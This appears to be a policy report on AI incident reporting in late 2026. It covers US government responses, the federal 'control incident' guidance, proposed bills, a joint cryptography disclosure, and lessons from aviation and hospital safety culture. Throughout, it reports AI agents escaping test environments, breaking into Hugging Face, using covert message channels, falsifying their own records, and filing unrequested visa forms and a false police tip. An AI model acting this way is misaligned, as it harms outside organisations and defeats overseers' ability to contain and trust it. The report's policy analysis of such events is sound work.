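After the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, told the software's maker, and resumed testing. The agents found another way out the next day. A duty to plan repairs and show that they worked might have kept testing paused for longer, perhaps until someone had tried to break out of the repaired environment. But each week of delay would set back a company racing its competitors, and no check could prove that every flaw was gone.

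GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models that attacked outside organisations during tests, and Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents had also set up unauthorised message boards. A short warning in early June that agents were using a shared software service to communicate would have given other developers a reason to check their own agents. The warning could have left out the method and been sent before the software's maker had a fix.

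## The United States government's response in late 2026

In mid-September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no federal law dealt specifically with what AI developers must disclose. Merken and Scarcella describe some general laws that might apply after an incident. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that concealed known dangers while advertising its AI as safe. The Justice Department could argue that a company had recklessly allowed its AI to commit a crime. But Fischer and Presta point out that the main anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. None of these laws requires a developer to report a near miss.

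The White House's plan for overseeing the most powerful models followed from President Trump's voluntary order of June. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the plan had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models caused before their release. The White House showed companies the final text in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they were working largely from memory. One source said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one. Without a copy of the text, companies can't reliably follow the rules, and outsiders can't tell whether companies have broken them.

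### The task force's demand

At the end of September, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that committed them to layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". He then named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. (The administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI".)

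After Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. The task force's leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The demand has little legal force. The task force has no authority from Congress, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so a company that waits a month to report does not break a law by ignoring the demand. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means right after an incident happens or right after the company detects it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip soon after detecting it, but more than two months after the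 model had sent it.

The government could still put pressure on an uncooperative company. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 40% of it abroad. Losing its foreign sales for one month would cost it about $667 million. If reporting an incident would cost $5 million, reporting is the cheaper choice when the developer sees more than a 0.75% chance that silence will lead to such a ban. By comparison, California's maximum fine is $1 million. But companies may doubt that Michael would block a month of exports over something as minor as a stray visa form, and they have no published list of what would lead him to act.

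On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks*, which are ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

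The system does not appear to be running yet. In early November, Hoefer described it as something Michael had been asked to design, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. Michael has published no form, threshold or deadline for developers to follow. Companies may be more candid with him because he is not a regulator who fines them, or less candid because he works for a department that buys AI and he has already threatened their exports.

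### When the AI system is the source

The day after that meeting, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published more precise guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

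The guidance introduces the term *control incident*. An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise explicit or implicit limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. In a cyber incident, a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent leaves its test and breaks into another company. Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking count as instructed, so the email trick from the hospital example would not cause a control incident. Here is roughly how the two definitions apply to some familiar cases:

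| Event | Control incident? | Cyber incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Probably | Doubtful, since the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems |
| Thieves use the email trick to steal passwords | No, because the agent is following the thieves' instructions | Yes |
| The hospital agent deletes patient records | Only if this broke a limit on its task | Doubtful, because the hospital gave it access |
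| The agent finds a new flaw during a hacking test | No, if it stays within the test | No |

The new definition covers escapes that hurt nobody, which California's law misses. However, it may not cover harm that an agent causes by doing its assigned task badly. If the hospital had told the agent to remove duplicate records, and the agent had wrongly classed some patients' records as duplicates, the mistake would arguably fall within its task. The patients would suffer just as much, so a reporting law would need a trigger based on harm as well as one based on broken controls.

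A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be if staff accidentally left a test computer connected to the internet for a week, but no agent used the connection. The visa applications were a near miss in the usual sense because they did no harm, but they would probably count as a full control incident under the guidance.

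There could be many such events to report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer. One thousand in three months would be about 11 a day, well below the 72 daily reports that CISA expects under its cyber rule. Near-misses would add to the 11.

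The agencies have also described the term inconsistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance requires no such impact and refers to the operator's limits rather than the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might therefore ignore forbidden messages between agents on its own computers, like those OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

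### What the guidance asks companies to do

The ten practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. They address many of the problems that came up in the Hugging Face attack.

Companies should give agents access only to what they need, route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Where possible, they should use computers that they discard after a single test and restrict how agents communicate. These measures would close the sort of channel OpenAI's agents used to send messages. Companies should also prepare a way to stop agents quickly, practise responding to incidents, and give outsiders somewhere to report them.

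For detection, the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems as monitors. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI to watch their models during tests because there was so much data. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to review the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case. In practice, people can check only a sample and whatever the AI monitors flag, so companies would also need to test whether the monitors miss things.

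After an incident, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and look for the root cause. At OpenAI, some agents had faked parts of their records, and the company's first explanation of the attack differed from the outside investigators'. Companies should also write an after-action report on what went wrong and what to change.

They should then strengthen their controls and check them before the agents resume work. Senior executives should be told the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart. This would have given someone at OpenAI a reason to involve senior executives in the decisions to continue testing in June and restart it in July, though the executives might have made the same choices.

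The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance sets up channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also recommends independent auditors. Some critics want established cybersecurity firms to do more of this auditing, because they think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

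All of this is voluntary. The NSA "strongly encourages" organisations to adopt the practices, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty. However, if a company publicly promised to follow them and did not, the Federal Trade Commission might call the promise deceptive. A court might also treat the practices as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

Hoefer notes that the candid reports requested in the guidance could also help people who sue the company, and voluntary guidance can't provide a safe harbour. The 2015 cybersecurity law might not protect such reports either, because an account of a model filling in the wrong visa form might contain no details of a threat or weakness.

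The agencies want companies to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies may rate the same event differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, names the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as another topic for future work. In the hospital example, work on this would help settle whether the hospital or the agent's maker should report the lost records.

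### Representative Moran's draft and other bills

A draft bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require AI developers to report dangerous model capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to alert Congress.

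Most importantly, it covers capabilities. If the hospital agent's testers found on Monday 1 March that it could discover serious software flaws by itself, the developer would have to report this by 8 March, even though nothing had gone wrong. If the department received the report on 8 March and judged the danger grave enough, Congress would hear of it by 10 March. California and New York would not require an incident report about the same finding.

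The deadline is longer than New York's 72 hours but would still have helped at OpenAI if the early warnings counted as safety incidents under the law. Reports on the warnings of 26 May and 27 June would have been due on 2 June and 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A report on the discovery of 5 July would have been due on 12 July, during the attack.

Moran has not detailed any penalty or means of enforcement. A duty without a penalty may still influence a company that cares about its reputation or its relations with the government, but it adds little to the accord that companies have already signed. The draft would also need a clear test for "dangerous".

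The Commerce Department makes some sense as the choice because it includes NIST, whose AI centre helped write the October guidance and could check technical findings. However, the Pentagon is designing Michael's system. Unless the two departments share reports, a company could have to report the same event twice, as hospitals already do with cyberattacks.

Other bills would give the government information without relying on companies to decide what is reportable. Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed one in July that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors, according to Lieu's office. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary government access to new models with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. A reviewer might find a dangerous ability that the developer had missed or preferred not to look for.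 But a review before release would not reveal what the model did later, so it could not replace incident reports.

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wants Congress to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who would work inside frontier companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

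The evaluators could matter most for information sharing. An evaluator stationed at OpenAI in June might have seen the alert about agents in the hacking test and disagreed with the decision to continue. This would help the government only if the evaluator could report the disagreement without the company's permission. The waiting period would give officials time to read a risk assessment before the company acted on it. Under California's three-month schedule, by contrast, a summary of the risks from internal use could arrive after a 60-day wait had ended.

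David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by keeping out competitors. Anthropic could benefit in this way. If the required tests and assessments cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion and 20% for one that earned $100 million.

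The objection is stronger against the power to block training than against a duty to share information. An official who can stop a model can favour one company over another, and established companies have the most money to spend on persuading that official. A short report after an agent escapes is a small burden by comparison, and it warns smaller competitors if the government passes it on. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers from the expensive tests while still requiring them to report escapes.

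### A disclosure without an incident

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

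The discovery was both a vulnerability and a capability finding, because it revealed weak cryptography and showed that AI models could find such weaknesses. It was not an incident, since no model had escaped or harmed anyone.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the discovery first. The government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The companies told the public three days later. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

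This resembles coordinated disclosure, but no single vendor can repair a weakness in a widely used algorithm. Many organisations have to replace the algorithm in their own systems, which can take years, so an embargo of 45 or 90 days would be too short. The companies instead published a warning that people could act on without knowing the details. They also brought forward their own adoption of the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

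When the details are withheld, a bank doesn't know which algorithm is weak, so it can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times had to rely on other sources to report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Naming the safe algorithms might have prevented some of the confusion, though each name would also have helped attackers narrow their search.

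Telling the government first also raises concern about a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American systems but also collects foreign intelligence, so it may have reason to exploit broken cryptography as well as to replace it. Critics raised the same concern about China's collection of software flaws. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but mentioned restrictions on access to the findings. A developer that expects to be asked to pause its research may hesitate to report its next discovery.

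Existing laws would probably not have required either company to report the finding. It is not one of California's four kinds of incident, does not fit the EU's definition of a serious incident, and is not a control incident under the October guidance. The companies could have used Gold Eagle, the government's voluntary clearing house for software flaws. But Faegre Drinker reports worries that Gold Eagle's platform could become a target, which would be especially serious if it held an unpublished way to break encryption.

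Moran's draft would probably have applied, if it counts the ability to break cryptography as dangerous. Each company would have had seven days to tell the Commerce Department, and Congress might have heard two days later. Because both companies disclosed without being required to, the draft would mainly have set a deadline and changed who was told first. More people would also have known about the weaknesses before any network had replaced the vulnerable algorithms, which is a good reason to let the department give Congress only a general warning.

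A legal duty would matter more for the next developer that makes such a discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may well do the same. If five developers each independently had a 90% chance of reporting voluntarily, the chance that all five would report would be about 59% (0.9⁵). The government might already know of the weakness from the first report, but it would not know how many companies could exploit it or how well they were guarding it. An American law would not apply to developers abroad. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

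## Whether reporting duties build a safety culture

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weak cryptography although no law required it. Supporters of reporting duties hope a law would make such openness a habit, so that staff look for dangers, speak up about them and see them fixed. An organisation whose people share these habits has a *safety culture*. The idea comes from nuclear power, and aviation has gone furthest in writing it into rules.

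### From Chernobyl to just culture

The term "safety culture" spread after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it later that year in a report on the accident. In 1991 the group defined it as a set of attitudes, in an organisation and its staff, that puts safety ahead of other goals.

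The group's first report mostly blamed the operators, who had broken rules during a test. Its revised report of 1992 gave more weight to the reactor's design. Lowering the control rods was supposed to shut the reactor down, but under some conditions it briefly raised the power. Engineers had seen this in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The designers warned the other plants and promised changes but did not make them, and the warning did not prevent the accident three years later.

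The British psychologist James Reason explained in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that managers can learn from mistakes only if people admit them, and that people admit them only if they expect fair treatment. People also stop reporting if nothing changes afterward. Reason added that in an emergency, authority should pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

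Fair treatment in this sense is called *just culture*. It protects people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. Flight Safety Foundation distinguishes this from a promise never to punish anyone, because just culture does not tolerate intentional violations. One of Reason's tests is whether another person with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same situation.

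Suppose an engineer gave the hospital agent permission to delete files because the company's standard settings included it. Most of the engineer's colleagues would have done the same, so punishing the engineer would only teach people to keep quiet. Punishment would be reasonable if the engineer had instead switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline, despite objections from two colleagues.

Although a law can set a deadline, name a recipient and forbid retaliation, it cannot easily make managers spend money on repairs. The Ignalina case suggests that a reporting system can fail because repairs go unfunded, even when the reports arrive.

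### How aviation got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the agency handed the scheme to NASA, which has expertise in aircraft but does not regulate airlines.

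A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude can use it like this:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and phone number on a detachable strip.
2. An analyst reads the account and may call the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot, keeping no record of the name.
4. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and, if the danger is urgent, sends an alert to the FAA or others who can fix it.
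5. If the FAA learns of the error some other way, it can still record a violation. But the pilot can show the strip and avoid a fine or suspension.

The last protection applies only if the pilot filed within ten days, the error was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it, which the five developers in the example about silence lacked.

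NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. ICAO's *States voluntary safety reporting system* lists similar schemes that followed in Britain, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Japan and elsewhere. Wei and Heim credit the American scheme with revealing hazards that no other source had shown, and note that the FAA involved the industry early in its design. It is much harder to say how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because simulators, engines and collision alarms improved over the same years.

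The NASA scheme is voluntary, but Denmark made reporting mandatory for air traffic controllers under a law that took effect in 2001. The law kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment. In the following year the national air traffic company received about 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from controllers reporting incidents that would previously have gone unreported.

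EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, similarly combines a duty to report with protection for those involved. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority, and normally three months to finish its analysis. Employers and states generally may not punish someone for an honest mistake that came to light through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must also consult staff representatives and write down how it will apply these principles.

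Even so, the EU's aviation safety agency told Flight Safety Foundation that people's decisions to report depend more on trust and expected consequences than on whether a reporting channel exists. It also mentioned the behaviour of local managers and whether staff hear that a report led to anything as factors. The regulation requires fair treatment, but a mechanic will probably judge it by what happened to the last colleague who reported.

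### More reports, safer hospitals?

The number of reports an organisation receives is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report:

*R* = *sN*

*R* rises if there are more events, *N*, or if people become more candid and *s* rises. The count alone can't distinguish the two.

In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight units at two hospitals, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found that nursing teams with better leadership had higher recorded error rates. She had expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors. The most likely explanation was that nurses in the better-led units felt able to talk about mistakes, so more mistakes were recorded.

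In a larger study of English hospitals, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) similarly found that hospitals reporting more incidents tended to have staff who rated their safety culture more highly, but that reporting rates had no clear relationship with death rates. The study cannot show whether reporting improved the culture or a good culture led to more reporting. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety because they depend on many things besides preventable errors.

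Staff reports miss most harm to patients. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared three ways of finding such harm in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Together, the methods found 393 events that had harmed patients. Trained reviewers who searched the records for warning signs, such as an antidote to an overdose, found 354. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught four, and would still have missed 98% of the events if they had caught twice as many.

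The most direct evidence on whether reporting changes culture comes from Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey's (2015) review of 43 studies. They found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change particular procedures, little evidence of better outcomes for patients, and very little that reporting had changed how people thought about safety. Many of the studies were not designed to detect such a change, so they don't rule it out. But the findings are a poor basis for promising lawmakers that a reporting duty will change an AI company's culture.

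The evidence from software is even weaker. Ali and Hicks cite a poll in which engineers who could discuss and address problems quickly also reported far more successful projects. But the poll did not define success as safety, and engineers may find it easier to discuss problems when a project is going well.

### The case against compulsion

A sceptic would say that mandatory reporting makes companies less candid. Once a report is a legal document, a company's lawyers will write it, include what the statute demands and leave out anything that might help a plaintiff. The engineers who understand the failure may never see the final version.

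Something similar happens after cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often ran the investigation, restricted who could see the findings, and increasingly told investigators not to write a formal report. The lawyers did this to keep the findings out of court, but it could deprive the company of the advice it most needed. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity “Near Misses”* also argues that fear of lawsuits and regulators inhibits learning, and proposes copying the NASA scheme for computer security.

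A duty can also discourage reports inside the organisation. Wei and Heim note that employees are warier of an internal system if the law makes their employer pass on reports with names attached. In a 2005 survey of American hospital leaders by Joel Weissman and colleagues, about two-thirds expected a compulsory public system to make staff less willing to report within their own hospital. Those leaders had an interest in avoiding publicity, and the survey recorded their predictions rather than how staff behaved.

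Companies may also read the duty as narrowly as they can. Some American breach laws exempted encrypted data. Wei and Heim describe companies that relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key and could decrypt the data.

*Learning from safety science* (2025), by Nico Ebert and colleagues in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, reviews reporting systems in established safety fields and identifies factors that encourage people to report: learning from individual cases, voluntary participation, freedom from punishment, an independent recipient, and feedback. Voluntary participation supports the sceptic's view, but a law could require or pay for the other four.

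Several of the schemes in this report show how these factors combine:

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Protects the reporter? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's scheme for aviation | No | Yes | More than two million reports |
| NASA's scheme for railways | No | Yes | Only 23 of about 800 companies joined |
| Danish air traffic control, from 2001 | Yes | Yes | Reports rose from 15 to about 980 in a year |
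| US rules on documents about car defects | Yes | No | Some carmakers gave evasive answers |

These are only four cases, and they differ in many other ways. But the Danish figures are hard to reconcile with the view that compulsion always makes people less candid, and the railway scheme shows that protection alone isn't enough. The carmakers fit the sceptic's prediction best. They had a duty to report but no protection, which is roughly the position of AI developers in California and New York.

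Ebert and colleagues do not measure how much each factor matters, and a review of systems considered successful may miss others that had the same features and failed. They also recommend sending reports of *noncritical* events to bodies that cannot punish. A regulator could still require reports of serious incidents, while those bodies received reports of near misses and weak controls.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

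Most people who see an AI danger first are employees, and in 2024 it emerged that some of them had signed away the right to talk about it. OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million at stake, refused to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

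In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or other violations, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

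The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements violated federal law. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. AIWI also reports that OpenAI adopted a policy against retaliation, and that Anthropic removed promises not to criticise the company from its standard agreements. These changes came from publicity and pressure. At the time, the only reporting duty for frontier developers in the United States was in President Biden's executive order.

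### What whistleblower laws protect

Three sets of rules now try to fill the gap, though one of them is still only a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
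| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | A security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Who can receive it | The attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company, an authority and, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or certain people inside the company |
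| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in 2025 and still a proposal in August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and tell its directors about concerns every quarter. This supplies some of the feedback that Ebert and colleagues recommend. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

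But the protection is narrow. An engineer who warned California's attorney general that the hospital agent deletes patient records would probably have trouble showing a danger on the scale of SB 53's *catastrophic risk*. The EU rules would protect the engineer only if the company had broken the law. The federal bill would fit best, because a specific danger to public health is enough.

None of the three protects people who report their own mistakes the way aviation's rules protect pilots. Whistleblower laws protect people who expose someone else's failure, but an American employer can usually dismiss an engineer for a mistake the engineer admits, such as giving an AI agent the wrong permissions. Other teams could learn most from these admissions, and people have to make them before anyone thinks of calling the attorney general.

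### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details.

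The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, one of the groups it had invited to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

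The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer, and some confidentiality rules protect the public as well as the company. Under Reason's test, the question is whether a careful colleague with the same job and instructions would have shared the same material. Answering it requires seeing the material and the rules, which an independent reviewer could do without publishing either.

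In the letter, the three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already weakened the culture of open disagreement among remaining staff. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this concern. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Staff who don't know exactly what was prohibited may avoid anything similar, including conversations with outside evaluators that their managers want them to have. A more specific explanation would have helped them, though OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for not giving one.

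SB 53 might not have protected the conversations with METR. The law probably covered the three employees, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. They would have a stronger case if they had also reported a qualifying concern to their managers or the attorney general, and if that report had contributed to the dismissals.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove. A company would find it equally hard to prove that it did not retaliate, so both sides have a reason to want an outside reviewer.

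### Aviation's conditions in AI companies

AI developers have some of what made reporting work in aviation, and in one respect they are better placed.

| Condition in aviation | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A recipient that cannot punish | Partly present. NIST accepts voluntary reports, but the EU's AI Office can fine the companies that report to it |
| Protection for people who admit honest mistakes | Missing in law |
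| Names removed from reports | Difficult, because there are so few companies |
| Staff organisations that help run the schemes | Missing |
| Reporters who share the danger | Mostly missing |
| Regular feedback to everyone in the field | Weak |
| An independent body that investigates accidents | Missing. Outside inquiries need the company's consent |
| Detailed records of what happened | Often present |

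Staff organisations matter because some of the FAA's other reporting programmes are partnerships with unions, which can speak for pilots who think their airline has treated them unfairly. Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has almost no such organisations. They also warn that if an AI regulator copied the FAA's close relationship with airlines, it might look like regulatory capture.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting may work better for risks that the reporters have a common interest in avoiding, or when safe harbours and other incentives support it. Pilots share such an interest because the dangers they report could kill them. Hospitals have less of one in reporting lost records, because the loss mostly hurts patients. Some AI dangers do give developers a common interest. If agents keep escaping from tests, for example, every developer may face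 tighter rules.

Aviation also has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate or fine anyone. The Belfer Center describes a workshop on copying this model for computer security. Participants concluded that the information technology industry lacked strong processes for learning from its failures and publishing the lessons.

The last row of the table shows an advantage AI has over aviation. A pilot's memory may be the only evidence of a wrong turn, but a developer can record each command an agent sends. These records make it possible to check how much the staff are reporting.

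### How to tell whether the culture has changed

An auditor could estimate the share of events that staff report by comparing two independent counts. Let *a* be the number of near misses that staff reported, *b* the number that auditors found in the agents' logs, and *m* the number that appear in both lists. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimated total is

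*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*

Here is how it might work at one company:

| | Reported by staff (*a*) | Found by auditors (*b*) | In both lists (*m*) | Estimated total (*N*) | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 | 20% |
| Second year | 90 | 40 | 24 | 150 | 60% |

Near misses fell by a quarter, but staff became three times as likely to report one, so the number of reports more than doubled. If the public saw only the number of reports, the increase might look alarming, and the company would have had a reason to prefer the first year.

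The method assumes that auditors are no more likely to find an event the staff noticed than one the staff missed. In practice, both groups will tend to catch the dramatic events, so the method would underestimate the total and overestimate the share reported. The trend could still be informative if this bias stayed about the same. The auditors would also need complete logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months and does not specify that they must cover an agent's use of tools or changes to its memory. If logs were kept for only six months, a yearly audit could find that half the year's logs were gone.

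Surveys could measure things that logs cannot, such as staff's willingness to report. *Predictors of employees' cyber incident reporting intention* gave 818 Dutch employees of government and related bodies short invented scenarios and varied the details. Participants were consistently more willing to report when the scenario suggested that others around them supported reporting. An outside group could give similar scenarios to AI developers' staff each year and ask whether they would admit a mistake of their own, delay a test, or talk to an invited evaluator. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, and staff would have to trust that their employer could not identify them.

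The decisions a company makes after reports would be better evidence of its priorities. A regulator could record how often a warning from staff delayed a test or a release, how long repairs took, and whether the same cause led to another incident. It could also ask what happened to the people who gave the warnings, including whether they were still at the company a year later. None of these figures would mean much alone, since a company with good safeguards may have few reasons to delay a test or a release.

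Any improvement would be hard to attribute to the law. Researchers studied breach notices by comparing states, but that would not work here because the same laws cover nearly all of the few frontier developers. The best available comparison is each company before and after a new duty begins. New York's duty takes effect on 1 January 2027, so anyone who wants to know how it affects candour among developers' staff would need to survey them before then.
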